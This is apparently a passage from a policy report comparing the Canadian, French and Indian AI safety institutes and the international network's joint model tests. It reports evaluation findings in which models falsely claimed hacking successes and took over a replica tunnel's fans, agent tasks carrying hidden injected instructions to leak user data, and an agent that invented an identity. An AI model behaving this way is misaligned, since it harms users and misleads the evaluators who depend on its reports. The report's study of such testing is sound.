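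The four rounds total about C$4.4 million, or 16% of CIFAR's C$27 million, in the first 16 months of a five-year programme. Spending at an even rate would have used about 27% by then. The comparison is a little unfair to CIFAR, because its money also helps Canada's three national AI institutes hire staff scientists, and the table excludes that support and running costs. Research programmes also tend to start slowly. The government does not seem to have published how much of the full C$50 million it had spent by late 2026.

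### Research chosen by academics

Each Catalyst Grant gives a team C$100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). A team that split the whole grant between two researchers would have C$50,000 for each and nothing left for computing. The grants therefore best suit laboratories that already have equipment and other funding.

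Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, leads a project on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Other teams are working on a tool to detect foreign interference and on ways to stop models memorising private information from their training data (infonews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). The work on memorisation could lead to a test fairly quickly, because an evaluator can check whether a model repeats personal details when prompted. Research on a model's hidden reasons would take much longer to turn into a routine test.

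The two Solution Networks are larger groups that work together for longer. One studies what courts should do about AI-generated evidence, and the other tries to reduce AI models' bias against dialects spoken by linguistic minorities.

Most results so far are early. Davidson highlights a system to help civil society groups detect disinformation campaigns, and work at Mila, the national institute in Montreal, on the risks of companion chatbots. The Vector Institute, Mila's counterpart in Toronto, assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Of the three projects, this is the closest to a safety institute's work. It shows that people in Canada can compare many models, although it covered reliability rather than dangerous capabilities.

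At the launch, Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* questioned whether the institute would prioritise the most serious risks of the next generation of AI. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. But *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the research programme's directors chose to start with known and emerging risks. The awards mostly match that choice, and none of the projects CIFAR has highlighted tests whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

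### Canada's million for the Alignment Project

In July 2025 Canada joined the Alignment Project, a group of funders led by the British institute. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Canada pledged C$1 million, about 3% of the C$29 million total reported in BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

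CIFAR used the C$1 million to fund four Canadian projects, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, although the headline gives the impression that Canada sent the money to Britain. Each project receives C$165,000 for one year, along with computing resources and expert support, and may get a second year. The first year costs C$660,000 in total. The remaining C$340,000 would be enough to extend two of the projects, if CIFAR intends to use it that way.

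Three of the projects are fairly theoretical:

- Zhijing Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave.
- Linglong Kong, at the University of Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after its release.
- Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is using simulated physics data, for which researchers know the true answers, to study how models learn.

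The fourth is more obviously useful to evaluators. Bei Jiang, at the University of Alberta, is trying to measure failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. If an evaluator sends a model 10,000 independent prompts and sees no failures, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that handled 100 million similar prompts a day could fail 30,000 times daily. To rule out a rate of one in a million by the same method, the evaluator would need about three million prompts without a failure. Jiang plans to use statistical tools designed for rare events, which could allow such estimates with far fewer tests.

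If this works, the British institute could use the method as easily as the Canadian one, so the work is a good contribution to the international effort but a poor way to add to Canada's testing ability.

### Work directed by the government

The government chooses the projects in the second track, and the NRC carries them out with Canadian and foreign partners. The 2025 *Question Period Note* from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry that hosts the institute, counts 13 projects. Their subjects include detecting deepfakes, making robots safer, exploring the risks of AI agents, and developing benchmarks and evaluations.

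The last group matters most for testing ability, but the briefing does not give its size or the cost of any project. Even if the office cost nothing, 13 projects sharing C$4.6 million a year would receive about C$350,000 each. That could pay for two or three people, or for fewer people and some computing.

The institute has also contributed to joint tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. With Australia, it leads the international network's research on AI-generated content, and it published an agenda for that research in July 2025. A July 2026 post on its main web page has advice on what information evaluators should share.

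On this record, the institute is at level 2 because it takes part in tests of released models but has published little to show that it builds and runs demanding tests of its own. It could reach level 3 by using the NRC's benchmarks, and may already be there if officials have used them without publishing the results.

The institute also has an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto company that trains general-purpose models, to collaborate on safety research and testing. A month before the launch, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that startups would be more likely to take part if tests covered what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Those tests are useful, but a government also needs to know about dangers that no customer will ask about. The ministry has mixed motives, because it wants both to protect Canadians from unsafe AI and to help Canadian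 AI companies grow.

### Who works at the institute

ISED describes the Canadian AI Safety Institute's office as responsible for "policy coordination and international engagement". On an earlier version of its website, the institute promised to use "in-house expertise" alongside the country's researchers, but did not give a number of experts.

The government does not seem to have published the office's headcount or its number of evaluators, and its public documents do not make clear who runs the office day to day. The institute's website gave a shared email address as its contact. CIFAR names the research programme's two directors, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, and counts more than 55 experts in the programme. Most of these experts are professors with their own laboratories, so the government cannot count them as its evaluators.

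The government probably has between zero and ten evaluators working on the institute's projects, most of them at the NRC. This is a guess based on the budget and the list of projects, and a published headcount could easily prove it wrong.

When a member of parliament asked about the most advanced AI in February 2026, Mark Schaan, a senior official in the ministry, mentioned the institute first. He then mentioned an advisory council on which Bengio sits and LawZero, Bengio's new research organisation, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Ottawa evidently has good access to advice from leading researchers. Bengio's advice is valuable, but he doesn't work for the government, so it cannot assign him to test a model.

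### How quickly could Canada test a new model?

If an American company released a model that was unusually good at hacking, and ministers wanted to know within a week whether Canadian banks were at risk, the institute would need tests, computers and staff.

Tests are the easiest resource for Canada to find. The British institute's Inspect software is free, and the NRC and the Vector Institute have some experience with evaluations. A test of network attacks takes more specialised work, but Canada could ask Britain for help.

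The institute's access to computing is harder to judge, though it would matter mainly if the institute were testing a large open model. ISED runs the government's programmes to expand computing for AI, but it designed them for researchers, innovators and small businesses. The institute might get a share, but there is no evidence that it has priority access, as its British counterpart does.

Staffing is the main difficulty. CIFAR's grants are far too slow for this purpose. The first came almost seven months after the launch, and the Alignment Project grants about seven months after Canada joined. The British institute published its findings on Mythos within six days of the announcement. A standing agreement with the NRC should allow a much faster response, perhaps within weeks, if the right staff can leave their current projects. A team at the Vector Institute might be faster still, because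 it could rerun existing tests on a model already on sale. But Davidson describes CIFAR's programme as independent, and neither track appears to give officials a right to call on academics at short notice.

Canada could fix this without hiring a large staff. The office could sign contracts now with two or three laboratories, pay them to keep a few evaluators available, and agree in advance who would have access to sensitive results. There is no sign that it has done so.

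### The argument over grants

One argument for grants is that they reach researchers at Canada's three well-known AI institutes, many of whom would never take a job in a ministry. When the government launched the safety institute, Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, pointed out that many of Mila's researchers were already working on safety (CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024)). For C$100,000, which would probably not pay one experienced evaluator for a year, the government gets a year of work from a team led by Bengio.

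Grants also give researchers experience in testing. A postdoctoral researcher who spends a year measuring how models fail could later become an evaluator at the NRC or in another country's institute. Academics can also publish results that would embarrass a company or a minister, which is an advantage over South Korea's institute, where companies can block the publication of their results.

Another argument for sharing is that Britain has many more evaluators than Canada could afford, while Canada is unusually strong in basic research, so each country could do what it does best. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October, takes this approach by combining Canadian research with British expertise in testing. The two governments plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

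The case against funding outside research is that grants pay for research projects, while a government in a hurry needs tests done on request. Professors choose subjects that interest them and that they can publish on. When a one-year grant ends, the postdoctoral researcher may leave with most of the practical knowledge. Most universities are also badly equipped to handle the secrets involved in some of the most important tests, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous or how to break into a power grid.

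Canada cannot yet count on Britain for staff exchanges or coordinated evaluations, because the October agreement promises only to explore them. The agreement does promise to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes alliance. But Britain's access to new American models, and therefore what it can share about them, depends partly on the US government.

The grants are good value, but Canada seems to have little else. If an evaluator costs C$200,000 a year, a team of ten would cost C$2 million, or a fifth of the institute's original annual budget. South Korea tested 42 models with about six evaluators. A Canadian team of that size could run quick tests itself and would know which professors to consult about strange results. The C$23 million outside CIFAR's share could probably have paid for such a team from the start, so a lack of money only partly explains the lack of in-house testers.

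### Another C$50 million

The government seems to have accepted part of this criticism. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in June 2026, promises C$50 million to expand the institute's ability to track new risks, do technical research and "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". At the launch in 2024, an official had told Hemmadi that the government was still deciding which risks to test for and whether to seek access to models before release. The strategy makes evaluation a more definite part of the institute's work, but does not settle whether the government will seek early access.

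The strategy also leaves unclear whether the money is new. It promises C$50 million, the same sum as in 2024, without giving a period or mentioning the earlier grant. The promise of money to "expand" the institute suggests that the funding is new, and *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) lists it among the strategy's funding pledges. If the money is new and also covers five years, the institute's budget will double to C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap. If the government has counted the 2024 money again, the institute will have to do more work with no additional funding.

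How the money is divided will matter as much as the total. In the strategy, the government also promises C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses. Separately, it promises funding for about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are posts meant to attract and keep leading researchers. Three of the four Alignment Project grants went to holders of these chairs. Canada will therefore probably gain academic experts whatever happens to the institute, which strengthens the case for spending the new C$50 million on evaluators and computing.

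The ministry may find it hard to hire them. In *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada’s 2026-27 Departmental Plan*, it expects spending cuts to remove about 614 full-time posts by 2028–29. The cuts cover the whole ministry, and the plan's main examples are business and innovation programmes, so the institute may not be affected. But the cuts give the ministry a reason to prefer grants, which fund work without adding civil servants.

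## France and India: institutes made up of existing bodies

India announced its AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, and France launched its institute the next day. Less than two weeks later, the two countries co-chaired a global AI summit in Paris. Both governments formed their institutes from existing bodies, an approach that lets a government announce an institute quickly. By December 2026 the French bodies had tested whether AI models could help with cyberattacks or provide dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. In March 2026 the Indian government still described its institute's tools as under development.

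### Four members and two supervisors

The French institute is the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA. Its researchers and engineers come from four public bodies, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of the institute's scientific day in December 2026:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
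- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a government team that gives regulators technical help with digital services.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers the French bodies together with the Directorate General for Enterprises, in the economy ministry. ANSSI belongs to the secretariat, and PEReN is attached to the directorate. Inria and LNE are separate public establishments with their own management, so the secretariat and the directorate probably have to persuade them more often than they can instruct them.

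The Cour des comptes, France's public auditor, noted in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that the government had created no new legal structure for INESIA. The institute therefore cannot employ evaluators, sign contracts or receive grants in its own name. Its evaluators remain employees of the four members, with the same pay, managers and other duties as before.

ANSSI gives no number of staff for the institute. The most useful figure would be the number of full-time equivalents in each member body.

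### €36 million and no one to pay it out

The auditors found that the government had set aside €36 million from France 2030, a national investment programme, for the institute. That is about £32 million, or roughly half of one year of British funding. By 30 June 2025, five months after the launch, the government had not committed or paid any of it.

France 2030 usually relies on an operator, such as the state investment bank Bpifrance, to run each scheme and distribute its money. The government had not yet chosen an operator for INESIA. An institute with its own legal status might have been able to receive the money directly, although new public bodies are also slow to start.

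The auditors' figures for other AI schemes in the same part of the programme help show whether five months was a long wait.

| Scheme | Announced | First money committed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving AI for local authorities | June 2023 | July 2023 | 1 |
| DeepGreen, open software for AI inside devices | April 2023 | November 2023 | 7 |
| Test facility for AI chips in devices | November 2021 | December 2022 | 13 |
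| Test facilities for health, farming and other sectors | November 2021 | July 2023 | 20 |
| INESIA | January 2025 | None by June 2025 | More than 5 |

By this standard, INESIA's delay was normal for French AI programmes, which the auditors criticised in general for starting slowly. But a 20-month wait matters more for an institute that is supposed to keep up with new models than for a farming project. In November 2025 the Cour des comptes was still urging the government to put INESIA into practice.

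In October 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). That is a little over a third of €36 million, and it may be part of that sum or separate from it. The programme is likely to do more to improve evaluation methods than to add people who can test a model at short notice.

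If an evaluator costs €120,000 a year, including equipment, €36 million would pay for 100 evaluators for three years, about as many as the British institute's technical staff. France would not spend all of it on evaluators, but it could have afforded a far larger team than South Korea's six. INESIA had no way to spend its money in its first months, which supports the conditions view.

### A road tunnel, the Linux kernel and a forged signature

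INESIA presented its work at the scientific day on 7 December 2026. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described that day's publications as the institute's first. They came just over 22 months after the institute's launch.

The members had worked in four areas. ANSSI explains three of them:

- **Cybersecurity:** how much a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system.
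- **Chemical, biological and related threats:** what sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry a model gives out.
- **Manipulation of information:** what position a model takes on the narratives in public debate.

The fourth area is AI agents. ANSSI's description of it repeats the sentence about cyberattacks word for word, apparently a copying mistake, so it is unclear how the agent tests differ from the others. ANSSI says the work informs its security advice on deploying agents.

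Cybersecurity has the fullest public record, because ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on it. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) reports that the tests involved a replica of a road tunnel, a forged signature and flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. AI models took control of the replica's fans. Tunnel fans clear smoke during a fire, so an attacker who did the same in a real tunnel might kill people.

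The models impressed about as much as they stumbled, in Boero's summary, and they still reported successes they had not achieved. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on a model's own report. In the tunnel, it is fairly simple to check whether the fans responded. If a model reports a flaw in the kernel, however, a specialist has to read the code and reproduce the fault. ANSSI employed such specialists long before INESIA existed, which is the best argument for building an institute from ANSSI's staff.

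The biology and chemistry tests matter because Canada's funded projects and Singapore's two main areas of testing mostly don't cover dangerous capabilities of this kind. ANSSI says that AI researchers, engineers and national security experts worked together, but it links to no technical report on the tests. Secrecy may be justified, because a list of the dangerous questions that a model answers correctly would help people who intend harm, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests were any good.

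The defence secretariat is a suitable host for the work on public debate because it also runs Viginum, a service that watches for foreign interference online. Viginum and Inria signed a partnership in March 2025. An evaluator could, for example, take a false story that a foreign state is spreading, ask several models about it in French, and count how often each repeats it as fact. Viginum would know which stories to choose and could use the results, since ANSSI says the institute's work helps the state detect and describe foreign manipulation.

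On this evidence, France is at level 3, at least in cybersecurity, because the institute's members built and ran demanding tests. ANSSI does not mention testing any frontier model before release, so there is no good reason to put the institute at level 4.

For 2027, the institute plans to strengthen its methods, follow how experts diagnose AI incidents, and work more closely with other French evaluators and with foreign institutes. It also wants to build "sovereign" skills in adversarial methods, meaning French expertise in red-teaming. That suggests its evaluators still depend partly on techniques from abroad.

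### What the members would have done anyway

A test run by one of INESIA's members is evidence of what France can do, but weaker evidence of what INESIA added. By the time INESIA launched, LNE had specialised in measuring AI performance for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, covering language processing, image processing and robotics (LNE, 2025). Those evaluations predate INESIA, and most of them probably had little to do with frontier models.

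The members were also already used to working together. In February 2025, days after the launch, ANSSI led the publication of a risk analysis on AI and cybersecurity with Inria, LNE, PEReN and others, which they must have begun before the institute existed. The analysis warned that users tend to underestimate cyber risks and recommended a balanced approach to the opportunities and dangers of AI.

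A more recent example is PANAME, a free software library that checks whether an AI model has memorised personal data. CNIL (the French data protection regulator), Inria, ANSSI and PEReN released its first version on 7 December 2026, the same day as INESIA's event, according to *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (Lausson, 2026). ChatGPT once revealed data it had stored when it was made to repeat the word "poem". PANAME lets developers look for such leaks before somebody else finds them. Three of INESIA's four members helped to make it, but so did CNIL, which is not a member and has its own legal reasons to want such a tool.

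| Work | Bodies involved | Would it have happened without INESIA? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,500 AI evaluations | LNE | Yes, it came first |
| Risk analysis, February 2025 | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN and others | Almost certainly |
| PANAME, December 2026 | CNIL, Inria, ANSSI, PEReN | Probably |
| Cybersecurity report, December 2026 | ANSSI, Inria, PEReN | Perhaps, with a narrower scope |
| Tests on biology, chemistry and public debate | AI and national security specialists | Less likely |

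The last column is a judgement, and only the first answer is certain. ANSSI had good reason to study AI hacking with or without an institute, especially after Mythos alarmed governments in April 2026. The biology and chemistry tests are more likely to be new, because they bring together people who understand language models and people who know which facts about a pathogen are dangerous, and the two groups usually work for different employers. A defence secretariat with a mandate from the Prime Minister is well placed to get them to work together.

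### Trust, European rules and the case for an authority

The French government's first reason for creating INESIA was public trust. Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI, said the institute would help people use AI with confidence, according to Indiplomacy. A government press kit, *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025), presented INESIA as part of "taming" AI, alongside public discussions in cafés. In a poll that the auditors cite, 64% of French respondents expressed negative feelings about AI, compared with 54% of Germans and 50% of Italians. But INESIA cannot increase trust in AI among people who have never heard of it, and it published nothing of its own for most of its first two years.

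The second reason was that France already had the experts. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) described the institute's mission as bringing together the main national bodies in the field. Prestige may also have been a reason. Boursorama portrayed France as far behind the United States and China in building AI models but hoping to have some influence over their safety.

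A third reason was European law. LNE lists support for regulation as one of INESIA's three missions, along with evaluating the reliability of models and making advanced models secure. The EU's AI Act requires checks on medical software and many other AI products besides frontier models, and LNE already offers companies help with the new rules. France also coordinates the only project preparing the EU's future testing facilities under the Act. Using the same bodies for safety research and compliance testing avoids building two sets of laboratories.

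Compliance testing, however, compares a product with existing requirements, while evaluating frontier models often involves working out what might go wrong before there is a requirement. Compliance testing has paying customers and legal deadlines, so a laboratory that does both may keep postponing frontier evaluations. The four areas that INESIA presented in December 2026 suggest that this has not happened so far, perhaps because the defence secretariat set the agenda.

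*Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, a paper from the think tank Institut Montaigne that predates the Paris summit, proposed a more ambitious design, in which a French AI authority would mainly carry out rigorous evaluations of AI and also serve as the French part of a European system. Such an authority could have had its own staff, budget and director, and parliament would have known whom to question if a test was not done.

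The government may have been right not to create a new authority. It would have competed with ANSSI and Inria for the same few specialists, and perhaps spent its first year on offices and appointments. If it had also become a regulator, developers might have been reluctant to show it unreleased models, as Pralle and colleagues feared would happen in Germany. But these are mainly arguments against a large new regulator. The government could have given INESIA a director, a budget and ten permanent evaluators, and left all other staff in their existing organisations.

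### India's hub and the projects it inherited

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the Indian institute alongside a much larger offer of computing power. The ministry had found suppliers for more than 18,000 GPUs, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). IndiaAI runs the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme to support AI with computing, research and training. The institute was to begin as part of the mission's "Safe and Trusted" branch.

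The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which universities, research institutions and companies join the hub and take on projects in that branch. Its stated aim was to help researchers and developers create tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety. On this description, the institute would organise and pay for work, much as Canada's does, but it is unclear whether the hub would test any models itself.

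Officials had begun preparing well before January. In a written answer to the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2024), the government said on 20 December 2024 that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society groups and international bodies about the institute's scope and how it should operate. The answer also covered projects that the mission had already selected. Their subjects included:

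- explainable AI, which tries to show why a system reached a decision
- testing for AI governance
- tools for auditing algorithms.

The government presented eight projects along with the institute, all from its first call for proposals, according to LatestLY's *IndiaAI Safety Institute Launched by MeitY Under IndiaAI Mission*. These were probably the projects in the December answer. If so, India's institute inherited its first research, as Singapore's did.

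Inherited projects can still be useful. A tool that audits an algorithm for bias is close to what an evaluator needs and could be adapted to language models. But the mission chose these projects for a general programme on responsible AI, before the institute existed and could specify its needs. None of the three subjects covers biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### What ₹20 crore could buy

The initial funding discussed for the institute was ₹20 crore (200 million rupees), which is less than £2 million and close to the ¥380 million that Japan's institute received in its first supplementary budget. This money was only planned, and the French case shows that planned funding can take a long time to be paid.

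The 2025–26 budget gave the wider IndiaAI Mission ₹2,000 crore, one-fifth of the mission's total planned spending, according to IMPRI's *IndiaAI Mission (2024)*. The ₹20 crore would be 1% of that year's allocation and about 0.2% of the whole programme. South Korea's spending on AI was similarly large relative to its spending on AI safety, and the same caution applies here.

For an institute without its own evaluators, ₹20 crore could achieve a lot or very little, depending on how officials divide it. Split equally among eight projects, it would give each ₹2.5 crore, enough to fund a university team for a few years. If an experienced evaluator in India cost ₹40 lakh (4 million rupees) a year, the same money would employ ten for five years. That team would be larger than South Korea's, but it would leave nothing for outside research.

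Computing power need not be the obstacle either. South Korea's evaluators have roughly 40 GPUs, while 1% of the 18,000 in the announcement would give the Indian institute and its partners 180. The government offered those GPUs to startups and researchers across the country, so the institute would have to ask for a share, but it is part of the programme that distributes them.

### A year later

Under India's AI governance guidelines, issued in November 2025, the institute supplies technical expertise on AI safety and existing regulators handle enforcement. This division of labour is sensible and similar to the British one. It also means that other parts of the government will expect more from the institute. For example, a financial regulator that suspects a bank's chatbot of giving bad advice would need an expert who can examine the chatbot soon.

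India hosted the next global AI summit in February 2026. The following month, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as connecting universities, startups, companies and government bodies through its hubs and spokes, and said that tools and frameworks were "being developed". This was fourteen months after the announcement and just after a summit at home, so an official magazine had good reason to publicise any finished test. The lack of any mention suggests there was none. This is weak evidence, since such magazines simplify, but it is consistent with the institute's design.

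India therefore belongs at level 1 for now. This placing is less certain than France's, because a partner university may have built a good test without much publicity. If the institute asked a partner to run such a test on a released model and used the result, it would reach level 3 in that field.

### Tests that nobody else will write

India's best reason for having an institute is that foreign evaluators are unlikely to look for the harms that matter most there. The country has 22 officially recognised languages and hundreds of millions of people who may use AI in a language that developers tested lightly or not at all. A bias benchmark from the United States will probably cover race and sex but not caste, so a model could pass it while treating Indians differently according to their surnames.

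An evaluator could test a model for caste bias by writing 500 requests for advice on a small loan, then copying each one and changing only the surname to one associated with another caste. Native speakers would translate the pairs into, say, Hindi, Tamil and Bengali and check that the meaning had not changed. The evaluator would then send all 3,000 prompts to the model and compare its answers within each pair. A consistent difference would be evidence of bias, and a difference that appeared only in Tamil would show that testing in English is not enough.

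The work suits universities, which have linguists and social scientists as well as programmers. It also costs little, and its results would interest any company that wants Indian customers.

But the test also needs maintenance. Developers release new models every few weeks, and somebody has to rerun the 3,000 prompts each time, replace questions that have leaked into training data, and tell the ministry when a result gets worse. Professors have little incentive to do this, but a hub with two or three evaluators could do it easily.

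Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, raise a similar problem. India's IT Rules of 2021 already require social media platforms to act promptly against them, so the government can punish a platform that ignores a fake video. But before the government recommends a detection tool, it still needs the institute to test whether the tool works on Indian faces, accents and languages.

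### Saved time, or nobody in charge?

The main arguments for an institute without its own staff are speed and quality. The French members already had offices, security clearances, computers and experts at launch. Their specialists could keep working on real cyberattacks and return to AI tests with fresh knowledge. If a later government loses interest in INESIA, ANSSI will still know how to test a model's hacking skills, whereas closing a separate institute might scatter its team. A new institute of 20 people would also probably struggle to build a replica tunnel, find flaws in the Linux kernel and study foreign propaganda within two years.

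The public results do not show that building INESIA from existing bodies saved France time. INESIA took 22 months to publish its first work. Britain published evaluations within about 16 months of funding its taskforce, even though it first had to recruit most of its experts. South Korea's institute was testing models within about two months of opening. INESIA's members may have briefed ministers privately long before December 2026, which could matter more than publication for a national security body. Even so, a government that already has ANSSI and Inria should expect to move faster than one starting from scratch.

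The most plausible reason for the delay is that all the organisations involved had other work. Two supervisors and four members shared responsibility for INESIA, and in mid-2025 none of them could yet spend its money. Japan's institute complained about a similar structure. France did better because some of its members do technical work themselves and the defence secretariat had a clear use for the results. France was therefore able to produce tests without creating a new body, but probably later than necessary.

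India's institute is also made up of existing bodies, but its centre is weaker. France's members are state bodies, two of which answer to the institute's supervisors. India's partners are universities and companies that applied for grants, and, as in Canada, officials probably cannot call on them at short notice. Until the institute's central hub employs evaluators, the ministry will mostly get tests on the subjects its partners proposed.

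Both governments could fix this cheaply. France could name one member as responsible for each of its four areas, publish how many full-time evaluators each provides, and let a single operator pay for the evaluators. ANSSI is the obvious choice for cybersecurity, but ANSSI's account names no lead body for biology and chemistry. India would also need to hire a few people, which even ₹20 crore would cover.

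## Joint tests and access to unreleased models

Of the six institutes, all but India's belong to an international network whose members published three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. A small institute could use these tests to gain practice and check its methods against those of other countries. There is no sign that any of the models tested was unreleased. An institute needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, and during 2026 the US government gained more influence over who gets it.

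### A network of ten

Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The governments that signed its founding document, the Seoul Statement, wanted their institutes to complement one another and use compatible methods. According to CSIS, they set no specific goals and said only that members might coordinate research, share information and build evaluations together. In September 2024 the US government confirmed ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya was the only one that had not signed the Seoul Statement. Germany and Italy had signed it but were not on the list.

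In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a sign of the members' focus on the science of measurement. The new name omits the word "safety", which the UK and the United States had already removed from their own institutes' names that year.

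Since then the members have mostly published guidance. In February 2026 they listed the practices they agreed on for automated evaluations and the questions they had not settled, according to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. Later that year, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, they completed their first best-practice guide. The guide covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform as well as it can, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

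France's institute published a separate paper for evaluators who are short of time, computing power or access. It advises them to ask which decision a result could change, start with a light test, and run more thorough tests only if the first one finds something. This advice is probably more useful to South Korea's institute, which has six evaluators, than to Britain's, which has a hundred.

### One maths test, three scores

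In the pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta had already released. They used school maths problems, a reading test that included unanswerable questions, and a benchmark in 14 languages. Models already scored close to the maximum on the maths and reading tests, but this did not matter much because the institutes mainly wanted to know whether they would get the same results.

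On the maths problems, Singapore initially measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared their code and found two causes of the gap: how their software picked the answer out of the model's text, and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

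The gap on the reading test was wider. The American team spent more time on its instructions to the model and scored 82.7, compared with Britain's 73.3. A government that compared two models using scores from different institutes could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference between the models.

Singapore was the only one of the six with a documented role in the pilot. The Canadian and South Korean institutes opened that month.

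### Ten languages and a lock of hair

In early 2025 the members tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led the work and ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both open models, in ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Native speakers at the participating institutes then judged the answers.

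*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable, but it does not identify which model got which score. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and their safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks.

A language model also judged the answers, so the members could see how far to trust an automated judge. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones. In one case, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model being tested explained what the test would need and added some warnings. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warnings, while the human reviewer rejected it because it would still help someone run the test.

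Translation caused other problems. One prompt was meant to get a model to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's reviewers, who were judging the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016. Most languages also had few reviewers, and the results came from a single run.

The UK led a separate set of tests on cybersecurity, to which France contributed a benchmark of its own.

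### Agents that leak, cheat and hack

The July 2025 exercise was about AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK the part on hacking. Singapore's part used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. There were three kinds of task:

- A harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse.
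- A harmless request involving a file or web page with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger.
- A harmless request that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and a smaller open one 23%. In the earlier language tests, both models tested gave acceptable answers to well over half the prompts, but those models and tasks were different, so the comparison is loose. The pass rate also does not separate dangerous behaviour from incompetence. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use its tools on the tweet-like tasks.

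The numbers are rough for other reasons too. A difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and each result came from a single run. The tools were simulated, and some agents detected this. One made up an identity for a social security application while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient.

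For the hacking part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 puzzles that require an agent to break into a system or solve a similar security problem. The benchmark affected the success rate more than anything else they varied. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.

Two findings from the hacking tests could help a small institute save money. The evaluators gave each model ten attempts at a puzzle and up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. Going beyond five attempts barely reduced the uncertainty in the results, and the models gained little from more than a million tokens. Allowing five attempts of up to a million tokens each would cut the maximum number of tokens per puzzle to a fifth. The actual saving would often be smaller, because many attempts ended well before the limit. These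 findings may not hold for the strongest models of 2026, which can work productively on a task for much longer.

### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did, based on the published reports. The table gives its findings for the second-wave institutes.

| Country | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and hacking, early 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
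|---|---|---|---|
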